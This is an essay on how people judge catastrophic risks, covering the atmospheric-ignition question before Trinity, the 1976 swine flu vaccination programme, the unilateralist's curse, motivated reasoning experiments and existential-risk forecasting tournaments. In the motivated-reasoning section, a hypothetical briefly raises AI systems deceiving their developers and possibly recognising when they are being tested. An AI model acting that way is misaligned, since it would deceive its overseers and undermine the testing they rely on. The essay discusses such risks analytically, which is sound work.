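Rudner wrote in 1953 that he would like to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question. They had at least considered the danger, first in 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned.

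In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, recalled that he worked on the problem and found ignition incredibly unlikely, while J. Robert Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they would need further experiments to confirm that ignition would not happen. At Los Alamos, Teller had Emil Konopinski go through the calculation in detail. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602.

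The atmosphere can burn only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. In very hot air, nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists called the ratio of the rate of energy loss to the rate of energy production the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, that each fusion releases the largest plausible amount of energy, and that all this energy stays where it is produced. Even so, they found that at every temperature the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times production. To heat a large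 enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Because the stakes were high, the physicists asked whether the air would be safe even on the worst assumptions, and they told their readers that these assumptions were exaggerated. They would have made the engineer's mistake if they had presented the result as their best estimate.

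The reassurance was weaker at the time than it later seemed. The 1946 report came a year after Trinity, although Bethe insisted that the answer had been absolutely clear before the test. The report ends by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a proper experimental basis. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates, but the experimenters were not told directly why. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

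Many retellings say the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage in which about three in a million is the threshold above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculated chance is slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The whole account is open to doubt. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him.

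If Compton did name a figure, it was originally a threshold for action, but by 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley was citing it as the estimated chance of disaster. Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. He had been less categorical after the war, when, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

Both of Bethe's statements can be right, because a calculation can show that something is impossible and still contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about tiny risks in general in 2010. Suppose the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatally flawed and, if it was, the air had a 1 in 100 chance of igniting. The overall chance would have been 1 in 100,000, already more than three in a million. Such flaws do occur. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb designed at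 Los Alamos exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Independent checks and new measurements therefore did more to reduce the risk than a more precise calculation on the same assumptions could have.

A threshold of three in a million also involves a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war had killed on an average day. Including the 10,000 trillion people who might live on Earth in future raises the expected loss to 30 billion lives. Whether to include them cannot be settled by physics. If Compton chose a threshold, he made that judgement secretly on everyone's behalf.

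### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976, a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. He and several other recruits had caught a virus usually found in pigs, and blood tests later suggested that it had infected more than 200 people on the base. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Few people under fifty had any immunity to the Fort Dix virus.

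*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), an inquiry by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg for a later health secretary, reconstructs the government's response. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, they thought a pandemic was possible, but nobody estimated how likely it was. On 13 March David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo recommending that the government vaccinate the whole population. He described widespread swine flu as a strong possibility and argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. On 15 March the health secretary told the budget director that there was evidence of a major epidemic coming in the autumn and that it was projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March President Ford announced the programme on television and asked Congress for $135 million.

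The decision to prepare was easy to defend on weak evidence, because it didn't require believing that a pandemic was probable, let alone that it would kill a million people. With even a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 people, the expected toll was 10,000 deaths. If the vaccine could prevent half of these, the programme would cost $27,000 for each death averted.

But Sencer's memo combined two decisions, to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Only the first was urgent. At the meeting on 10 March, an adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. His colleagues did not pursue the question. They had a reasonable argument against stockpiling, which was that influenza could spread across the country faster than doctors could give the injections. But they could have accepted that argument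 and still taken into account what happened between March and October.

No outbreak followed the one at Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus and saw only mild illness. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had at first supported the programme, began to argue for stockpiling the vaccine. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, which delayed the programme, but in August Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme on 16 December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

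Later studies attributed roughly one extra case of the syndrome to every 100,000 vaccinations, and about one patient in twenty died. Vaccinating 200 million people would therefore have caused about 2,000 cases and 100 deaths. If a pandemic would have killed 500,000 people and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths, vaccination could be expected to save more lives than it took as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 2,500. The chance was probably well above that in March but may have been below it by October. Officials could not have done this calculation because nobody knew the risk of paralysis in advance, but they could have asked again whether the danger was still large enough to justify injecting healthy people.

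Neustadt and Fineberg criticized the specialists for overconfidence in theories based on meagre evidence and for their zeal to make politicians do the right thing. They also faulted officials for committing themselves to more than they had to decide in March and for failing to prepare for reconsideration. They wrote knowing that no pandemic had come, which makes such criticism easier. Thirty years later, Sencer still maintained that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. This is a good defence of making the vaccine, but it does not explain why the plan set no date or condition for reconsidering it. Neustadt later recommended that decision makers in general ask Alexander's question beforehand, namely what new facts, arriving by when, would make them change course.

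### When several groups can act alone

Ford needed money from Congress and vaccine from the manufacturers, so several groups could have stopped the programme. Other actions need only one willing group. Szilard's attempt to keep the neutron measurements secret failed as soon as Joliot's group published.

Suppose that five groups can each take an action that would do harm, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one group acts. With N groups and an error rate of p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For twenty groups with the same 10% error rate, it is 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the tendency of auction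 winners to overpay, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

The curse can arise even when no one is grandiose or biased. Every group in the model wants the common good, and its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The 41% figure assumes that the groups err independently. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one acts will be closer to 10% than to 41%.

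A group that wants to act should therefore consider why nobody else has. Suppose the action is initially as likely to be harmful as beneficial, each group judges such things correctly 90% of the time, and one group favours it while four have considered it and declined. The odds are then 729 to 1 that the action is harmful. In practice, the other groups may never have thought of it, in which case their inaction is little evidence against it.

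Often a group cannot find out what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues show that it can still compensate by demanding a larger expected benefit before it acts. In one version of their model, the true value of the action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each group's estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. A group on its own should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Few people could do this calculation in a real case, so the paper also suggests simpler rules, such as holding a majority vote or deferring to existing institutions. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in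 February 1975.

Such rules would also have stopped some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful lone dissenters better than harmful ones, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public. They also note that a single group can do harm by blocking a good action, as when one country vetoes a treaty, and that this risk too rises with the number of groups able to act alone.

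They advise groups that cannot resolve a disagreement to "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher who thinks her colleagues underestimate a danger can go along with their decision while still giving her own probability. If she changed it to match theirs just to keep the peace, the next vote would include one fewer independent judgement.

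## How wanting a conclusion changes reasoning

An engineer who raises her estimate of a dam's risk of collapse because a town lies below it may not know she is doing so. She easily recalls dams that failed. She checks the reassuring inspection report twice and the alarming one once, and she reaches an estimate of 2% feeling that the evidence led her there. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains how this can happen to someone who is trying to be honest.

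Kunda distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. Both wishes affect which memories, arguments and methods people use. People who want the right answer use the methods they think best, while those who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it. But even they can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have built the opposite case if they had wanted a different answer.

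### Building the case

Suppose a safety researcher and an engineer at an AI company disagree about whether AI systems will deceive their developers on a dangerous scale. The researcher left medicine ten years ago to work on the problem, and her career, friendships and sense of having done the right thing all depend on the danger being real. The engineer owns shares that will make him rich if the danger is small.

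People who want to reach a conclusion start by searching their memory for support. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Similarly, the safety researcher may think first of Szilard, who was right about the bomb when Rutherford was wrong, while the engineer may think of the famines Ehrlich predicted and the swine flu pandemic that never came. All of these are real precedents, so neither person has to invent one.

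People also look harder for faults in evidence they dislike. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides found more fault with the study they disagreed with, such as small samples and missing controls, and their views moved further apart. Suppose a company runs 500 tests on a new AI system and never catches it deceiving anyone. The safety researcher asks whether the system could tell that it was being tested, and the engineer sees no need to ask. If the testers had caught it twelve times, the engineer would have asked whether the scenarios were realistic, and the safety researcher might not have. Both questions are good, but each person asks only the one that casts doubt on results they dislike.

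People can check results unevenly even when they have no cause to defend. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, studied 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. They showed the applicants six real trials in which a type of teaching programme had worked, then asked them to analyse data from an imaginary trial of a similar programme. The data file recorded missing test scores as 99. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s would find that the programme had either clearly helped or clearly done harm, depending on which version of the file they had been randomly given. The correct answer was that it had no effect. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it made the programme look harmful.

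These applicants wanted a job and had no stake in the teaching programme, so surprise alone was enough to make them check. Checking surprising results first is sensible for an analyst, but if everyone in a field does it, the remaining errors will tend to match what the field already believed.

Wanting a conclusion can also influence which method people use to reach it. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The witness is right 80% of the time and 15% of the city's cabs are green, so the chance that the cab was green is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. Most people ignore how rare green cabs are and give a much higher figure. But when experimenters asked people to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, those people took the rarity into account. Kunda notes that they may simply have thought harder, but either way, having a side to defend led them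 to the better method.

The engineer can argue like the cab company's lawyer and point out that past predictions of the end of the world have all failed. The safety researcher can reply that AI differs from earlier dangers and that people should judge it on the details. Both methods have serious defenders, as MacAskill's dispute with Ord about priors showed, so either person can pick whichever supports their conclusion without breaking any rule of reasoning.

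### How far a wish can move a belief

People can believe what they want only as far as they can make a plausible case for it. In one of the experiments Kunda describes, people watched a man get a perfect score on a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to have him as a partner. They also thought luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it. But even his future opponents rated him above average, because they couldn't explain away a perfect score.

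Wanting a conclusion affects reasoning least when the evidence is decisive. Even Szilard could not dispute his failed experiments. Wishes have more influence when the question is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait when they can define it as they please than when an experimenter gives them a specific definition. "AI could be catastrophic" and "AI is basically safe" are both vague in this way. A forecast that a particular system will deceive its testers in at least 1% of trials by June is much harder to interpret to suit one's wishes.

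It isn't obvious which way the safety researcher's wishes push her. She would have misspent her career if the danger were small, but she also has reason to hope it is small, because otherwise her children may die. People tend to expect what they hope for. In a 1951 experiment, children who knew how many picture cards were in a pack were more likely to predict that they would draw one when pictures won points than when pictures lost points. The engineer's wishes mostly agree with each other, since he will get rich and survive if the danger is small. Critics who mention only the safety researcher's career leave out part of her motive, and nobody appears to have measured how such wishes balance out in people who work on catastrophic risks.

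A strong motive to reach a conclusion makes a person's testimony for it weaker evidence, but does not make the conclusion false. Suppose the safety researcher would call the danger serious 90% of the time if it were serious, and 60% of the time if it were not. When she calls it serious, a listener should multiply the odds that it is by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If she called it small, the odds should fall by a factor of four (0.4/0.1), because she would rarely say that if the danger were serious. The engineer has the opposite motive, so people should give his warnings more weight than his reassurances.

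### Telling a wish from a prior belief

Someone with no preferred conclusion can also judge evidence against their beliefs more harshly, and can be right to do so. Suppose 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are so flawed that they are equally likely to report either answer. The safety researcher thinks the danger is 90% likely to be real, and the engineer thinks it is 10% likely. A new study reports no danger.

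The safety researcher would expect a sound study to report this only 10% of the time, and a flawed one to report it half the time. She compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and concludes that the study has a 44% chance of being sound. The same calculation gives the engineer 88%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though they disagree about whether to trust the study. By the same rule, she should also lower her estimate of the danger from 90% to 50%. If she dismisses the study and stays at 90%, she has made a mistake, whether or not wanting a particular conclusion caused it.

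Prior beliefs could also explain much of the evidence for motivated reasoning. Opponents of the death penalty, for example, may have had good reasons, before the experiment began, to doubt that it deters crime. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference, though men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risks as minor. A wish to be healthy explains this pattern more easily than prior beliefs do.

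Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. He asked about a thousand Americans questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to give a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. The participants didn't know which, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

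A person who follows Bayes' rule would learn nothing from the message about its source. She has said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so she expects "higher" half the time from either source. But participants thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger for stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, the ratings fell in between. Participants were also biased towards believing good news about their own scores in the experiment. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

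Thaler models the bias as an imaginary piece of evidence. If p is the probability, before the message arrives, that the source is truthful, and a is the probability a person assigns afterwards, then log(a/(1 − a)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + φd. The term d is how much more attractive the message would be if true than if false, and φ is how strongly that difference sways the person, which is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Starting from 50%, a nine-point gap between welcome and unwelcome messages means ratings of about 54.5% and 45.5%, as if every welcome message came with evidence that had a Bayes factor of 1.2.

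That push is small, but it could add up. If a researcher gave the same push to ten uninformative results in a row, her odds would grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, raising a belief from 50% to 86%. Whether this happens over a career is unknown, and Thaler's participants were judging messages in an online experiment, not results in their own field.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a different property of Bayes' rule, that the order in which people learn facts should not affect their final beliefs. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real state ballot proposals. Participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading a reason for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, endorsements should matter more when they come first, but they did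 not.

In a second study, experimenters randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the facts, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Knowing which side they would defend seems to have changed how they read the facts.

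Party loyalty mattered in Thaler's experiment but not in this one, perhaps because Thaler chose questions on which the parties had long disagreed, while the ballot proposals had supporters in both parties. The result about arguing is more relevant to researchers who also campaign. A scientist who reads every new paper knowing that she will have to defend her position in public is in much the same position as participants who knew their side from the start, and so is a company's spokesman. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than personal traits. If so, the belief that one's work is world-critical may do much of its harm by turning researchers into advocates, and people who hold it without campaigning may reason about as well as anyone else.

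*Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to what Bayes' rule required. Kunda's account might suggest the opposite, since clever people can build better cases for what they want to believe, but the paper found little evidence of this in politics.

### Musicians with a calling

None of these experiments involved people with a sense of mission, so the studies of young musicians remain the closest evidence. Dobrow Riza and Heller found that players with a strong calling tended to rate themselves too highly. Players with high self-ratings were more likely to pursue music professionally, while awards did not predict who would. An inflated self-assessment is a risky basis for choosing a music career. In 2004, only 10% to 15% of students at even the most elite American conservatories had found full-time work in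 music by the time they graduated.

Dobrow Riza and Heller had expected players with a calling to overrate themselves. They reasoned that people tend to forget criticism of their performance in areas that are important to them, which fits Kunda's account of memory, and that a calling makes an area very important. Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas found that an early calling predicted willingness to ignore a mentor's discouraging advice as strongly after seven years as after six weeks. But the players reported their own willingness, and people who say they would ignore a mentor may not do so.

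Researchers who overrate their own ability are mainly at risk of overrating how much their own contribution changes the result. The music studies therefore give some reason to expect people with a strong sense of mission to exaggerate their own importance. They give much less reason to expect such people to exaggerate the danger, because a love of music doesn't depend on any belief about the state of the world. A calling in these studies is also a passion for an activity, whereas someone may work on pandemics out of duty without enjoying it.

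Auditions and competitions regularly test musicians' opinions of themselves. People who study catastrophes that have never happened get little feedback of this kind, so an inflated self-assessment could last longer among them. But the sense of calling may not have caused the high self-ratings, since a confident temperament might produce both.

### Whether high stakes make people careful

Someone who thinks civilization depends on her work has a strong reason to get it right, so she might take more care than other people. Kunda reviews a good deal of evidence that wanting to be accurate helps judgement. People who know they will have to justify a judgement to others rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In one study they also predicted strangers' answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. However, in two experiments by Philip Tetlock, having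 to justify a judgement reduced bias only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. Such incentives had no effect on some biases, including hindsight bias.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of much larger stakes on 1,236 students in Nairobi. In one puzzle, a woman tests positive in breast-cancer screening. One per cent of women screened at her age have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 10,000 women, 80 will have cancer and test positive, and about 950 will test positive without having it. Her chance of having cancer is therefore 80 in 1,030, or about 8%, but people usually give a much higher figure. Other puzzles tested whether an irrelevant number influenced the students' estimates, whether they could work out how to check a logical rule, and whether they could resist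 an answer that seems obvious but is wrong.

The students could win either $1.30 or $130. The larger prize was more than their typical monthly income. Those playing for $130 clearly tried harder, spending about 40% longer on the puzzles. But in five of the six types of task, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students playing for $1.30. They did better only on the questions with a tempting wrong answer, and only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even for $130, they got 40% to 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 economists and students of experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by 25% between no prize and the small one, and by another 25% between the small prize and the large one.

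The students solved short puzzles for money in a laboratory session, while a researcher has years to learn a better method, consult a statistician or repeat an experiment. Enke and colleagues think that the students often lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that extra effort could not supply it. Kunda had reached a similar view from older studies, concluding that wanting to be accurate helps people only if they have a better method and recognize that it is better.

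The students also had no reason to prefer one answer to the puzzles, so the motive that critics worry about was missing. Kunda suspected that when people want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion, they may put the extra effort into building a stronger case for that conclusion. Those with the most to lose from being wrong might then defend their beliefs hardest. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test this. If she is right, high stakes could make both the safety researcher and the engineer write longer and better-referenced arguments without bringing either closer to the truth.

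When physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they assumed the worst at each uncertain step. The high stakes gave them a reason to use this better method, as well as to think for longer.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

In the most direct test of whether convictions influence real research, 158 social scientists in 71 teams used the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as welfare. Before the work began, the organizers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

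Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared these estimates with the teams' opinions. Among estimates from teams that opposed immigration, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, against 2.8% among teams that favoured it. The average estimates differed little until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, after which the gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd. Five choices about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. Kunda's account would predict this if researchers were choosing among defensible methods with a conclusion in mind. Other participants, who judged the methods without knowing which team had used them, rated those of teams on both sides below those of moderates.

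Breznau and two colleagues had earlier analysed the same experiment and found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the teams' results. Borjas and Breznau rightly object that this analysis held the teams' choices of method constant, so it would miss any effect that opinions had on results by influencing those choices. But their own result has a different weakness.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers and traced the result to what they call a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's statistical model gave each disciplinary background its own baseline. As the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains, some teams were alone in their category, so the model could match their average results exactly, whatever their members thought about immigration. As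 a result, 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis had no influence on the measured effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include these estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

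In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They add that their original paper had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and second-hand data. They also had a reason to include disciplines, since a person's training may influence both their politics and their choice of methods. But that reason doesn't justify sorting disciplines in the one way that leaves four inconvenient teams without influence. Whether the coding was an error or a choice, a result that depends on it this heavily is weak evidence that convictions steer research.

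Only a few teams opposed immigration, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its result is not evidence that there is no effect. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would have wanted. A reader of the commentary pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) accused their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, of bias in return, noting that the two had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This might be a sign of bias, or Auspurg and Brüderl may choose studies they already have reason to doubt. But anyone can check whether four teams dropped out of the analysis without knowing the critics' motives. Borjas and Breznau call their own study exploratory. If they had fixed the coding of disciplines before seeing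 any results, as registered reports require, nobody would need to ask whether the results had influenced it.

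## Forecasting accuracy among researchers who study catastrophe

Like researchers who register their analysis in advance, forecasters commit to a probability before the event, so they can't adjust it to suit the result and other people can score it. If believing one's work is world-critical harms judgement, people who study catastrophe should forecast less accurately than others or tend to overestimate the chance of disaster.

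The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

### The tournament of 2022

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts and asked everyone to forecast again after a second debate. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so it tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted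 what the others would say.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their extinction estimates were similar. AI specialists gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for nuclear war, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who thought AI especially dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. A general belief that civilization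 is fragile would explain this better than researchers inflating the importance of their own field, which alone would give them no reason to raise their estimates for other risks.

Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that spending months debating catastrophic risks with strangers is a more unusual choice for an academic than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

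Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

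This is the tournament's best evidence for the critics, but the extreme long-run forecasts can be explained without assuming poor judgement. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous once it surpasses people at most tasks need not expect anything unusual in the next two years. The superforecasters likewise had no feedback to correct their low long-run estimates. Participants also blamed the format for their failure to persuade each other. They argued in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

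Long-run estimates also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds, such as one in a million, than when they gave percentages. That difference is far larger than the gap between 1% and 6%. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

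### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

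Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If twenty independent events each have a 3% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Someone who says "never" to all twenty therefore has a 54% chance of getting a perfect score and beating a forecaster who correctly said 3%. Similarly, someone who always predicts that there will be no nuclear or bioweapon attack will score well until one happens.

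Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still clearly failed to beat trend extrapolation and only weakly beat the assumption of no change. A researcher who trusts her own forecast over the median of her colleagues' is usually making a mistake, however important her work is.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about the rest of the century, and found correlations that were all close to zero. If believing in catastrophe harmed people's judgement in general, the most worried participants should have scored worst. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because with 169 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. The result does not support the claim that worried people are bad forecasters, nor does it give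 a reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of long-run risk on the basis of their better records.

### Expecting too much change

Experts and superforecasters did differ on particular subjects. Four questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and on each one AI did better than most participants expected. Experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, experts gave a 25% chance to the score AI reached, and superforecasters gave 7.2%. Across all four tests, experts gave the actual results an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

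On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on rapid progress in large language models. Someone who foresaw that progress would do well on every test, so the evidence is probably much closer in strength to that from a single question.

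The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

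In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where change came quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it didn't. Perhaps people who devote their careers to a subject tend to expect a lot to happen in it. But six questions from two fields amount to roughly two independent observations, too few for a consistent pattern to be surprising. Questions from ten or twenty fields, including some that nobody considers critical to civilization, would show whether experts generally expect too much change and whether those with a sense of mission do so more than others.

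The climate errors also don't seem to come from an urge to exaggerate danger. Cheap hydrogen and working carbon capture would make climate change easier to solve, so a forecaster with that urge would have predicted slow progress on them. The experts predicted fast progress, which looks more like enthusiasm for the remedies.

### Newer forecasts about AI

More recent records concern AI, and in most of them people expected too little change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but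 the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also criticised his own forecast that AI had a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

Almost nobody foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics, where it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, who might be expected to overrate AI's prospects, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

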